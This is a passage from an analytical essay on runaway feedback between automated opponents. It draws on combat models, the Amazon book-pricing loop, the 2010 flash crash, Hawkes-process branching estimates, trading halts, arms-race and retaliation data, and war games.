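Fighting also destroys the means to respond. Lanchester's equations describe this attrition. If A has u units and B has v, each of B's units destroys d of A's per second, and each of A's destroys c of B's, then:

du/dt = −dv

dv/dt = −cu

MacKay (2018) points out in *When Lanchester met Richardson* that cu² − dv² stays constant throughout the fight. A force's strength is therefore its effectiveness per unit multiplied by the square of its numbers, which is known as the square law. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) works through the case of exactly equal strengths, in which both forces shrink exponentially towards zero and neither wins.

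A small first strike upsets this balance. Suppose that A and B have 100 units each, that c and d are both 0.1 per second, and that A destroys 20 of B's units before B fires. B loses its last unit 11 seconds later, while A still has √(100² − 80²) = 60 units that it would otherwise have lost.

The size of this reward depends on how the weapons work. The square law assumes aimed fire, in which each unit can always find a target and move on to the next. REF's *How far can mathematical models of war and combat be trusted?*, a case study from the UK's national assessment of university research, contrasts it with the linear law, in which strength is effectiveness multiplied by numbers. The linear law suits units that fight one against one, or forces that fire into an area without seeing individual targets. Under this law, A would finish with 20 units, so its first strike would gain it only as many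 units as the strike destroyed.

MacKay combined Lanchester's equations with Richardson's. Let x and y now be the numbers of units in action. B's activity makes A send more units, at rate ky, and also destroys some of those already there, at rate dy. The two effects combine:

dx/dt = (k − d)y − ax + g

Attrition therefore reduces the reaction coefficient. For two equal forces, a joint rise changes at the rate k − d − a, and a gap between them changes at the rate d − k − a. The table uses the runaway pair with a = 1 and k = 1.2 per second.

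| Kill rate d (per second) | Joint rise | Gap between the sides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | grows at 0.2 | fades at 2.2 | both sides run away |
| 0.5 | fades at 0.3 | fades at 1.7 | settles |
| 2.0 | fades at 1.8 | fades at 0.2 | settles |
| 2.5 | fades at 2.3 | grows at 0.3 | the side that is ahead wins |

Attrition stabilizes the exchange when d lies between k − a and k + a. Below that range, each side sends units faster than it loses them, and the runaway continues. Above it, attrition prevents a joint runaway but gives an advantage to the side that strikes first, because the side that gets ahead destroys its opponent's units faster than the opponent can replace them.

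A kill rate of 2.5 per second is very high, but only its size relative to k and a matters. A force that takes minutes to bring up reserves might have a = 0.01 and k = 0.012. Attrition would then favor the side that strikes first whenever the kill rate per unit is above 0.022 per second, or about one kill every 45 seconds. Once the reserves have run out and no unit can withdraw, k and a are both zero, and the model reduces to Lanchester's equations, in which any advantage grows.

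*When Lanchester met Richardson, the outcome was stalemate* (MacKay, 2015) models an insurgency in which the typical long-term outcome is a stalemate. Following Seymour Deitchman, MacKay gives the rebels an advantage in that they can aim at the state's forces, while the state fires at rebels it can't see. The rebels' losses then depend on the product of the two sides' numbers. As the war grows, these losses rise faster than the rebels' reaction and eventually outweigh it.

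A version in which neither side can see the other shows the effect more simply. Suppose each side loses units at the rate dxy. If both sides rise together, x = y and dx/dt = (k − a)x − dx². With k = 1.2, a = 1 and d = 0.01, the runaway stops at 20 units in action on each side. Attrition of this kind always stops the runaway and gives neither side a reason to strike first. But each side is then losing four units per second, so the stalemate lasts only until reserves run out, which may take a minute for two drone networks, while governments and rebels can recruit for years.

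Larger reserves might also deter a first strike. Intriligator and Dagobert Brito argued that some arms races lead to peace, because each side acquires enough weapons to retaliate after an attack, and that some disarmament leads to war. *Arms Races and War Initiation* objects that their results depend on questionable assumptions about when a nuclear attack would be initiated or deterred. The argument is also weaker for automated forces, because fear of retaliation may restrain a commander who decides whether to attack but does not affect software that fires when its rule is met, unless someone has written the risk of retaliation into the rule.

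With three forces, the outcome depends on the goal programmed into each one, and the choice of goal may determine whether any of them survives. MacKay, Moshe Kress and Kyle Lin modelled three forces that each divide their aimed fire between two opponents. If each force's goal is to finish with as many units as possible relative to the others, either one force can beat the other two together or all three destroy one another. If each force's goal is only to reduce its own losses as quickly as possible, two may concentrate their fire on each other, which gives the weakest an advantage.

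### Chaos as a signal of war

So far, each side's response has levelled off at its ceiling. If it instead falls when the provocation becomes very large, the exchange can become irregular. In 1984 the physicist Alvin Saperstein proposed in *Nature* that irregularity of this kind in an arms-race model could signal the outbreak of war. His two nations take turns of one budget period each, and x and y are the shares of their resources that they spend on arms:

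x(n+1) = μ y(n)[1 − y(n)]

y(n+1) = ν x(n)[1 − x(n)]

The coefficients μ and ν lie between 0 and 4. Each nation's response rises until the other spends half its resources on arms, and then falls. In *Complexity, Chaos, and National Security Policy*, Saperstein explains the nonlinear version of Richardson's model by saying that an opponent's stocks can become "saturated" and therefore less dangerous.

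If the two nations are identical and start at the same level, both equations reduce to the logistic map, which biologists use for animal populations. Below μ = 1, armament dies out. Between 1 and 3, it settles at 1 − 1/μ, where the local loop gain is (2 − μ)². At μ = 3, the loop gain reaches 1 and armament begins to alternate between a high and a low level. As μ rises further, the pattern takes four turns to repeat, then eight, and so on. *Periodic and Chaotic Events in a Discrete Model of Logistic Type* puts the start of chaos at about 3.57. For unequal nations, *Two Coupled Logistic Maps* (Sprott, 1997) charts which pairs of coefficients between 3 and 4 produce chaos. Saperstein's map is the case in which each output feeds only the other side.

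Chaos here means that a fixed rule with no random element magnifies tiny differences until prediction becomes impossible. At μ = 4, if both nations start at 0.300, they reach 0.04 after ten turns, but if they start at 0.301, they reach 0.62.

Saperstein inferred that leaders in such a system lose control of events. He treated chaos as a model of crisis instability, in which a minor incident can lead to a major war, as two murders in the Balkans did in the summer of 1914. He compared the critical values of the coefficients to the speed at which smooth airflow over a wing becomes turbulent. A policymaker who knew these values could stay away from them, even without being able to predict what would happen beyond them.

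Saperstein and Mayer-Kress (1988), in *A Nonlinear Dynamical Model of the Impact of SDI*, applied a similar approach to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US plan for defences against nuclear missiles. They introduced small disturbances into a simulated race between missiles and defences and found that the disturbances stayed small for some starting arsenals but grew rapidly for others. *Complex dynamics and control of arms race* (1997) assumes that a transition to chaos is a transition to war and uses a control algorithm to stabilise the model. It also finds that complicated behaviour occurs only if neither nation has an absolute advantage in arms and in the ability to pay for them.

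But Saperstein's map does not represent fighting. Its variables are budget shares, which stay between 0 and 1 whether the pattern is regular or chaotic. The inference from chaos to war rests on an analogy between losing the ability to predict and losing control. The S-shaped pair shows that one can happen without the other, because at its upper rest point both sides are fully engaged and an observer can predict their activity exactly. Faria and Martynyuk interpret persistent swings in their own model differently, as a "chronic arms race" that neither explodes nor returns to peace.

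Sensitivity to small events doesn't require chaos. If both forces in the S-shaped pair start at 0.99, they come to rest, but if both start at 1.01, they escalate to a full exchange, even though the system is never chaotic. This seems to describe 1914 better than chaos does, because Europe moved from one lasting state to another and did not fluctuate between them. Saperstein and Mayer-Kress tested for chaos by checking whether a small disturbance grows, but a small disturbance also grows in an ordinary runaway.

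Chaos also depends on two features that a real pair of forces may lack: a response that falls at high levels, and division into turns. If a stronger provocation never brings a weaker response, A's level after each round trip can only keep rising or keep falling towards a limit, so chaos is impossible. If the two activity levels change continuously and without delay, they trace a path on a graph that can't cross itself, which rules out chaos whatever the shape of the response.

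Saperstein later became more cautious. He noted that several of his results, such as the finding that three rival nations are harder to stabilise than two, matched what political scientists already believed. Such agreement only weakly supports a model, since people could hold the same belief for other reasons. He also concluded that planners gained only one new tool from chaos, a way to predict when a system would become unpredictable.

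That tool may suit automated forces better than nations. Some of them act in discrete steps, and a network might respond less to a very large attack because its computers are overloaded or its rules require it to withdraw. Its engineers could measure whether, and how steeply, the response falls. If the pair were chaotic, two trials might end quite differently even though the sensors could not detect any difference in their starting positions, so a successful trial would be poor evidence about the next encounter.

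## Evidence from pricing and trading algorithms

Markets provide the most detailed records of automated rules working against each other. Online shops publish their prices, and exchanges log the time, size and parties of every trade, so researchers can look for loop gains, reaction times and branching numbers in real data.

### Two sellers and a biology book

In April 2011, a researcher looked on Amazon for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Used copies started at $35.54, but one seller wanted $1.73 million for a new copy and another about $2.2 million. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Michael Eisen watched the page until he worked out both sellers' rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

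Both rules made commercial sense. Eisen supposed that profnath owned a copy and wanted to undercut other sellers slightly. He guessed that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to attract buyers, so it had to charge more than profnath to cover buying profnath's copy if an order came in.

Each multiplier is a response ratio, and their product is the loop gain:

R = 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.268

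Both prices therefore rose by 26.8% a round and doubled about every three days. Ten rounds take bordeebook's price from $2.2 million to the peak of $23,698,655.93 that Eisen saw on 18 April. The next day, profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Nobody recorded the start of the climb, but if bordeebook's price began at the same $134.97, the number of rounds was:

ln(23,698,655.93/134.97) / ln(1.268) ≈ 51

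The two programs ran one round a day for about seven weeks before anyone stepped in. The price grew 176,000-fold in that time, roughly as much as activity grows in one minute in the earlier runaway with k = 1.2.

With profnath at 0.9983, R exceeds 1 whenever bordeebook adds more than 0.17%, so even a 1% margin would have produced a runaway, although the price would have taken 84 days to double and someone might have noticed before then. A price ceiling in either program would have worked better. If profnath had refused to charge more than $1,000, the climb from $106.23 would have ended after ten rounds, with bordeebook's price at $1,271.

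Eisen doubted that he had found the only such case, but this one came to light because the price was absurd. Pairs of programs with R below 1 attract no attention, so the case doesn't show how common runaways are. Within days, Eisen could predict both prices to several digits from the programs' behaviour alone, and he and his colleagues began to think about ways to exploit this. An opponent who can measure a force's response ratio this easily could also provoke the force deliberately.

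### The crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010, amid worries about Greek government debt. According to slides by the SEC and CFTC (2010), the two US market regulators, the S&P 500 share index was down 4.35% at 2:40 p.m. New York time and 8.58% a few minutes later. Much of the evidence about what happened comes from trading in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows this index and trades only on one electronic market, run by CME Group in Chicago.

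The regulators' main report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, begins its account of the crash at 2:32 p.m., when a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The company wanted to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

This rule contains a feedback loop. When the program sells a contract, the buyer may resell it, and every resale adds to the volume that sets the program's next target. The program's response ratio is 0.09, so its sales would grow on their own if each contract it sold led to more than about eleven contracts of trading, including its own sale. It sold some 35,000 contracts in thirteen minutes. If it kept to its target, the market was trading about 30,000 contracts a minute, roughly five times the average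 of the three previous days. Nobody can say how much of that volume the program caused, because the day was already hectic before it started. Its designers had used volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but during the crash volume rose while buyers were leaving.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, produced much of this volume. Regulators found that these traders traded over 27,000 contracts in the fourteen seconds before 2:45:27 p.m. but bought only about 200 more than they sold. They were mostly passing the same contracts among themselves.

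Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, examined these traders using records that identify the account behind every trade. They identified 16 high-frequency accounts among more than 15,000. Those 16 had handled about a third of all volume on the three days before the crash. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, either on those days or during the crash. Slower market makers never held more than 1,500. The fund wanted to sell more than twelve times what both groups together were willing to hold.

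The relationship between prices and the fast traders' holdings also stayed the same. On all four days, they tended to buy in the seconds when prices rose and sell when prices fell, then reverse this within about ten seconds. Market makers normally did the opposite at first, buying as prices fell, but their pattern changed in the crash. So the fast programs seem to have followed their usual rules during the crash. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell further as they sold.

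By 2:45:28 p.m., the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. The price then fell 12.75 points in about half a second as several traders sold 1,100 contracts. In its comment to the SEC, CME reported that the last six points of that fall took five milliseconds. The price fell about 90 times as fast in those milliseconds as in the rest of the half second. About 400 contracts traded in those milliseconds because of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next one.

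CME's software detected the danger of a cascade and stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could take place. The market then reopened with an auction. According to CME Group, the first bid was 1,056.50 and the price then rose more than 40 points. By 3:08 p.m. the E-mini had regained nearly all of its loss.

Many individual shares and exchange-traded funds kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below the securities' 2:40 prices.

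### What caused the crash, and what the pause proves

The regulators treated the fund's program as the trigger for the crash, but Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that several market participants disagreed. The data company Nanex argued that the program never placed orders that would execute immediately against waiting bids. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite a later study in which Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's sell orders were market orders, which do execute this way. They also cite another study, which found signs that trading was unusually one-sided hours before the crash.

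CME Group argued that the main failure was in the share market. Near the height of the crash, the E-mini's price range within a minute was as little as a fifth of the range for the largest fund tracking the same index. CME had an interest in defending its own market, but the figure suggests that the E-mini was steadier than the fund.

In 2015, US authorities alleged that deliberate manipulation had also contributed to the crash. They charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large E-mini orders that he meant to cancel. This practice, known as spoofing, makes other traders' programs react to supply that isn't real. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016, but his plea doesn't establish how much his orders contributed to the crash.

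These explanations are largely compatible. In a feedback model, the fund's sales are an external push, and other traders' responses determine how far its effects spread. The market might have avoided a crash if it had been calm, with plenty of buyers, or if the fund had not sold. For automated forces, the finding that fast traders kept to their usual pattern matters more than what triggered the crash, because it means a long record of orderly behaviour did not rule one out.

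Prices turned at the moment the pause took effect, and the regulators' slides date the rebound from it, but the pause may not have caused the rebound. This is one event, and with hardly any buyers left, the price might have been about to turn anyway. Individual shares kept falling without the pause, but their markets also had different traders and weaker demand, so comparing them doesn't isolate the pause's effect.

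Trading in the E-mini did not run away again after the five-second pause, so the market behaved more like the S-shaped pair, which a pause can bring to rest, than like the linear runaway. A simpler explanation is that the pause gave new buyers time to arrive and the auction matched them with the waiting sellers. If so, a pause that halted trading without bringing in new buyers would have achieved less.

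### Measuring the branching number

Analysts have tried to measure how close trading comes to a runaway in ordinary times. They use the Hawkes process, a model of events that make further events more likely. The rate of events at time t is:

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the background rate of events, caused by news and other outside influences. Each earlier event, at time tᵢ, adds an amount φ that depends on how long ago it happened. The area under φ is the branching number n. If μ is constant and n is below 1, n also equals the share of events that earlier events triggered. Market estimates usually pool all traders, so n doesn't separate one side's responses from the other's.

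In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) fitted this model to 24 million changes in the E-mini's mid-price, the average of the best bid and the best offer. They found n of about 0.3 from 1998 to mid-2000, 0.6 by late 2002, and between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007 to 2010. At n = 0.3, each outside influence leads to 1.4 price changes on average, and at 0.8 it leads to five. They linked the rise to automated trading, which spread in the same years. To check that n didn't just reflect the number of price changes, they moved each day's changes to random times that day, and the high values disappeared.

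On 6 May 2010, Filimonov and Sornette's estimate of n rose from about 0.72 to 0.95 at the peak of the crash. On 27 April, when prices fell by a similar amount after a cut in Greece's credit rating, n didn't change significantly. At 2:30 p.m. on 6 May, n was already above the 95% level of its usual range, so Filimonov and Sornette hoped it could warn of crashes. But by definition, one reading in twenty is above that level. With a new estimate every five minutes, this would happen about four times on a normal trading day.

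Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the same contract from 1998 to 2011 and found n close to 1 throughout. The two analyses differ mainly in how long an event's influence can last. Filimonov and Sornette assumed that influence fades exponentially and fitted the model in windows of 10 to 30 minutes. Hardiman and colleagues used a power law, which fades much more slowly, and fitted the model in two-month windows.

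To explain the rising estimates, Hardiman and colleagues generated artificial data in which n was always 1, but the fastest responses became faster over the years, as they had in the real market. When they fitted these data by the earlier method, n came out below 1 and rose steadily, much as Filimonov and Sornette had reported. The estimate rose because more of the responses fell within the method's short window as they became faster, although their total number stayed the same. With the power law Hardiman and colleagues used, about 68% of all responses to an event arrive within 30 minutes if the fastest take one second, compared with 84% if the fastest take a hundredth of a second.

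This alternative matters for the flash-war argument. Automation made each price change trigger more changes if Filimonov and Sornette are right, but only made the same number of responses arrive sooner if Hardiman and colleagues are. The second case would match speeding up Richardson's equations, which raises the growth rate without changing R.

### Why the method drives the answer

Long windows bring a different problem, which a simple estimate of n makes visible. Hardiman and colleagues give a formula for how strongly events cluster, and it implies that over long enough windows:

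n ≈ 1 − √(mean/variance)

The formula uses the mean and variance of the number of events per window. If events are independent, the two are equal and n is 0. If the variance is 25 times the mean, n is 0.8. But the formula can also give a high n when no event triggers another. For example, if half of the windows are quiet, with 50 events on average, and half are busy, with 150, the overall mean is 100 and the variance is 2,600. The formula then gives n = 0.80, although the true value is 0.

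Filimonov and Sornette (2013) raised this objection in their reply, *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*. They showed that the full fitting procedure can produce an n close to 1 for a mixture of independent events whose rate switches between levels. They also found that a few unusually long gaps between trades push the estimate up if the model uses a power law. In the real data, the longest gap was more than ten times the 99th percentile, while the model predicted about three times. They concluded that the claim that n stayed near 1 throughout was unsupported.

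Their criticism also weakens their own reading of 6 May. A crash suddenly changes trading conditions, which inflates the estimate of n, so part of the jump to 0.95 may come from the fitting.

Later work has mostly confirmed that the background rate is what makes n difficult to estimate. *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) found that n comes out too high unless the model lets the background rate vary over a few tens of minutes. An appendix to *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (2024) reports that calibrations with a varying background over several months reject n = 1 for markets. But a background that varies too freely can absorb real responses. *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* (2026) describes how slow responses and the background become nearly interchangeable in the fit.

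Recent estimates still differ. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) estimated n at about 0.80 from CME data, using an exponential model in which an event's influence decays over about 167 millionths of a second. *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) found trading in 2,787 electricity contracts close to critical in both normal and stressed periods. The average difference between the two types of period was only 0.0025, which is evidence against the idea that stress makes traders react much more strongly to each other. *Event definition and the branching ratio* (2026), which uses Intel share quotes, concludes that the total n can't show whether a market is near critical, because n depends on the background the analyst chooses.

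The evidence on reaction times is much firmer than the evidence on n. Both sides of the original dispute agree that short-term responses became more important as trading sped up. An outside analyst with only a log of incidents between two automated forces would have the same difficulty estimating n.

### Trading halts and their record

In 2010, US exchanges had a rule for halting all share trading, but after 2:30 p.m. only a 20% fall in the Dow Jones index could trigger it. The index fell 9.16%, according to the regulators' slides. Since 2013, the rule has used the S&P 500. A fall of 7% or 13% from the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the day.

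A separate rule called Limit Up-Limit Down covers individual shares, which had traded at the most extreme prices in the crash. It blocks trades outside a band around the average price of the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5% on either side for most of the day. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

The market-wide halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The index did not go on to reach the 13% trigger on any of those days. This is consistent with halts calming traders, but nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them.

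China's experience in January 2016 was much worse. Under a new rule, trading stopped for 15 minutes if an index of large companies fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the index fell 5%, and within minutes of trading resuming, its loss for the day reached 7%. On 7 January the market closed for the day less than half an hour after opening. Regulators then suspended the rule.

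Economists call the suspected mechanism the magnet effect. Traders who expect a halt may sell early, while they still can, and their sales bring the halt closer. In branching terms, n rises as the price nears the limit, so the safeguard strengthens the feedback just before stopping it. Chinese shares were also falling for other reasons, so we can't tell from the two days how large this effect was. The gap of only two percentage points between the triggers probably strengthened the effect, since traders had little time to sell once the market reopened after the 5% halt.

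CME's five-second pause gives traders much less reason to rush than a market-wide halt does, because few would lose much by waiting that long. The pause is also triggered by the risk of a cascade of stop orders, whereas market-wide halts are triggered by the size of the day's fall, which everyone can easily watch. A designer of cut-offs for armed systems would face a similar choice, since a limit that both sides can see approaching may encourage them to act before it applies.

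### Where the comparison with forces breaks down

The pause in the E-mini applied to all traders at once because every trade went through CME's computers. No trader had to agree to it or trust a rival to observe it. Two hostile forces have no such common system, so if one pauses, the other can continue. The case of the two Amazon sellers is closer to this situation because no shared mechanism limited their prices, and their programs kept responding to each other until one seller intervened.

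Exchanges can also undo some of the damage, as they did after the crash by cancelling trades at prices 60% or more away from the 2:40 levels. The sellers of the biology book reset their prices, and there is no sign that anyone had paid millions for a copy. No such correction can restore a destroyed aircraft or bring back its crew, so a runaway between military forces in a strait may be disastrous even if it stops by itself after a minute.

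Traders' motives also restrain them. When a price falls far enough, buyers can profit by betting on its recovery, which pushes it back up. Fast traders also limit their holdings to avoid large losses, and they can stop trading when the market behaves too strangely. On 6 May, such withdrawals helped cause a shortage of buyers, but they kept the traders who left safe. By contrast, an armed force that stops responding may lose its weapons, and no third party gains by stepping between two swarms to absorb their fire.

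In some ways, markets look more dangerous than automated forces. Bordeebook's program could keep multiplying its price indefinitely without using anything up, whereas a force can run out of interceptors. Thousands of market participants can also join a sell-off within seconds, but two drone networks can't bring in new forces that quickly.

Investigators of an incident between two automated forces would also have worse records. Kirilenko and colleagues could identify every account in the E-mini because one institution had logged both sides of each trade, and experts still disagreed about the crash's cause. After a military incident, each government would hold only its own logs and have reasons to keep them secret, so investigators would start with records of only half the loop.

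## Evidence from conflict data, war games and language models

Researchers who study how armed opponents react to each other have used arms budgets, daily deaths, laboratory experiments, war games and, more recently, simulations in which language models act as national leaders. They have no record comparable to the E-mini's trading log. Much of their evidence concerns people rather than automated forces. But people write the rules that automated forces follow, so a reliable estimate of how strongly people respond would be a useful starting point.

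### Arms budgets

Some states have announced how they will react to their rivals. Before the First World War, Britain aimed to keep a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined, which amounts to a response ratio of 1 with respect to their combined size. Most governments state no such rule, so economists have to estimate the coefficients of Richardson's equations from records of military spending.

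Smith reports that most surveys of these estimates find only limited evidence for stable equations. India and Pakistan seemed to be an exception, because their military spending between 1962 and 1997 showed signs of a steady action-reaction process. That relationship seems to have broken down after 1997, at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. Nuclear weapons may have changed how much each side cared about the other's conventional forces. If so, the coefficients depended on technology, and a software update could change those of two automated forces overnight.

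The earlier fit may also have been partly luck. An economist has to decide whether to measure spending in constant dollars or as a share of national income, which exchange rate to use, how many years to allow for a reaction and which other influences to include. Smith notes that the results are sensitive to these choices, and that researchers can keep changing them until the results match what they already believed. The choices also make a negative result hard to interpret, because the fault may lie in the measure rather than in Richardson's idea.

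Even a perfect fit may not determine the response ratio, because very different processes can produce the same data. Economists call this the identification problem. Richardson's figures for 1909 to 1913 are an example. He assumed that the two alliances had equal coefficients, so the slope of his line, 0.73 per year, estimates k − a but doesn't determine k and a separately. Every row of this table fits his line equally well.

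| Decay coefficient a (per year) | Reaction coefficient k (per year) | Response ratio k/a | Loop gain R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 8.3 | 69 |
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 4.7 | 22 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 5.73 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| −0.73 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, neither alliance reacts to the other. The negative decay coefficient means that each budget grows faster as it gets larger, perhaps because of pressure from domestic arms industries. A common rival could have a similar effect, since two states that both arm against a third will raise their budgets together even if neither reacts to the other.

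The order of events doesn't settle the question either, because governments act on expectations. A state that expects its rival to build warships may order its own first, so its reaction appears in the records before the rival's order.

The best evidence would come from a change on one side that is unrelated to the other. Suppose A's budget rises by £10 million after an election fought on domestic issues and stays there, and B's budget later settles £5 million higher. If nothing else has changed, B's response ratio is 0.5. Such cases are rare among governments, but engineers can create them in tests.

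### Retaliation day by day

Daily records of a long conflict provide far more data than annual budgets. In *The Cycle of Violence?*, Jaeger and Paserman (2008) studied daily deaths on each side of the Second Intifada, from the start of this Palestinian uprising in September 2000 to January 2005. More than 3,200 Palestinians and about 1,000 Israelis died in that period.

In a draft of the same paper, Jaeger and Paserman (2005) estimated a reaction function for each side, an equation that predicts one side's deaths today from recent deaths on both sides and other factors that might affect the level of violence. They then tested for Granger causality, which exists when the past values of one series improve a forecast of a second series beyond what the second series' own past provides.

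Israeli deaths helped to predict later Palestinian deaths, but not the reverse. This was true both for the number of deaths and for whether any had occurred, regardless of how many past days were included. It also held before, during and after Operation Defensive Shield, the large Israeli offensive in the West Bank in spring 2002, although the estimated coefficients changed somewhat. *The Cycle of Violence?* concludes that there was no evidence of a predictable "tit-for-tat" cycle.

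Taken literally, this would make one of the two response ratios zero, so R would be zero too. Israel's retaliation could be severe, but it wouldn't provoke the next attack. However, the estimates capture only the net effect of violence. In Jaeger and Paserman's account, violence can increase the other side's attacks through a desire for revenge, or reduce them by deterring attackers or killing the people who organise them. If an Israeli strike led to an extra attack about as often as it prevented one, the average response would be zero, yet some individual exchanges would still escalate.

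Deaths are also an incomplete measure of activity, because a rocket that lands in an empty field may still be a response. In a column for VoxEU, an economic research website, Jaeger and Paserman listed non-lethal violence among the factors they still planned to examine.

Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher (2010), in *Both sides retaliate in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict*, found that Palestinians as well as Israelis retaliated, although earlier studies had described Palestinian violence as random. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, an Arabic newspaper, they used data from 2000 to 2008 that covered 4,874 Palestinian deaths, 1,062 Israeli deaths and Qassam rocket attacks. They analyzed the data with vector autoregression, which predicts each type of violence from the recent past of all the types.

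The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Haushofer and colleagues counted rockets and covered three more years, during which Israel withdrew its settlements from the Gaza Strip and the form of the conflict changed. They could therefore have found a response in rocket fire up to 2008 that did not show up in deaths up to 2005.

The difference may also arise because the level of violence rose and fell over the years. Suppose a conflict alternates between long calm phases and long intense phases, with equal total time in each. On a calm day, the probability of an Israeli death is 10%, and one Palestinian dies on average. On an intense day, the probability is 40%, and five Palestinians die on average. Neither side responds to the other within a phase. Even so, an average of 4.2 Palestinians die on the day after an Israeli death, compared with 2.6 on the day after no Israeli death,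 because a day with an Israeli death probably belongs to an intense phase. A changing background rate can distort estimates of the branching number for markets in the same way.

After Golan and colleagues criticized the 2010 analysis, Haushofer and colleagues wrote in *Reply to Golan et al.* that such changes in level were not a concern, because they had allowed each calendar year to have its own average. They had chosen years instead of political events to avoid arbitrary choices. But an average for the whole of 2002 can't represent a surge that lasted weeks. According to Jaeger and Paserman's draft, more than 100 Israelis and close to 250 Palestinians died in March of that year.

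Including each side's own recent deaths in the equations removes part of this effect, but probably not all. Shared phases tend to make each side's violence predict the other's, so they could help explain a two-way result more easily than a one-way one. The evidence is therefore stronger for an Israeli response, which both studies found, than for a Palestinian one.

Estimates of this kind contain the right sort of quantity, such as deaths on one side for each death on the other, but multiplying them to get R would give false precision because researchers disagree about whether one of the two responses exists at all. Total deaths can't replace these estimates, because the two ratios they give are inverses of each other and multiply to 1 in any conflict. In the 2010 data, for example, 4.6 Palestinians died for every Israeli, and 0.22 Israelis died for every Palestinian.

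A single response ratio may also be too simple. A follow-up study by Jaeger and Paserman, *Israel, the Palestinian Factions, and the Cycle of Violence*, separated Israeli deaths by the group that claimed the attack. Palestinian deaths tended to follow attacks by groups linked to Fatah, the ruling party, but not attacks by Hamas, Islamic Jihad or other factions. Jaeger and Paserman suspected that this difference was related to the factions' positions on a two-state settlement. An automated force would respond this selectively only if its sensors could tell the groups apart and its designers had written a different rule for each.

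### How a perception error becomes a loop gain

Commenting on the 2010 study in *An eye for an eye* (2010), the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher said that people explain their own behaviour by their situation and other people's behaviour by their character. Both sides of a conflict may therefore see themselves as victims who only respond, "without appreciating their own causal role". A laboratory experiment shows that a similar imbalance can arise in the sense of touch.

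In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill and colleagues (2003) had pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's finger through a device that measured the force. Each person was told to press exactly as hard as the other had just pressed, but the force grew by about 38% per turn on average. This happens because the brain predicts and discounts the sensations caused by its own movements, so a push feels weaker to the person giving it than to the person receiving it. People matched the force much more accurately when they set it with a joystick instead of pressing directly.

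Each person followed a rule of matching the force they felt, which is a response ratio of 1, but the perception error raised the actual ratio to 1.38. The loop gain was therefore 1.38², or 1.9. At this rate, a push after eight turns is 13 times as strong as the first one.

In general, suppose A's and B's rules have response ratios r and s, and A overstates B's activity relative to its own by a factor e, while B overstates A's by a factor f. Then:

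R = r × s × e × f

If both rules return 0.9 units for each unit received, the designers expect a loop gain of 0.81. But if each side's sensors consistently overstate the other's activity by 15%, the actual loop gain is 1.07 and the exchange grows. Random errors that average zero don't have this effect.

Automated forces may well develop such a bias, because a network can count its own launches exactly from its log but has to infer the other side's from radar tracks, and one aircraft may produce two tracks. In the strait, B counted two jammed interceptors as shot down, which made A look more active than it was. Tests with accurate inputs would miss this error because the rule works as designed.

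The finger experiment measured a response ratio more directly than the budget and casualty studies did, because the researchers knew what the participants had been told to do, recorded every push and had both participants in one room. But the participants weren't opponents and had nothing to gain or lose, so the ratio of 1.38 is not an estimate for any armed force.

### War games with people in command

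Military researchers can observe decisions about weapons directly in war games, where people play commanders in an invented crisis. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND, describes a game in which players commanded crewed and autonomous systems in an East Asian crisis. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve.

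The players' changes to the rules during the crisis would complicate any estimate of a response ratio. A force that responds weakly in peacetime might respond much more strongly just when its opponent does the same. But the outcome also depended on the players, the scenario and the organisers' judgement of how future weapons would behave, so a single game can suggest how escalation might happen, but not how often or how strongly.

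The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg used war games, surveys and discussions to study how military decision-makers respond to the loss of an aircraft, according to The Forge, an Australian defence website. In comparable situations, they retaliated less aggressively when the aircraft was a drone than when it had a crew. This would lower the response ratio, and therefore the loop gain.

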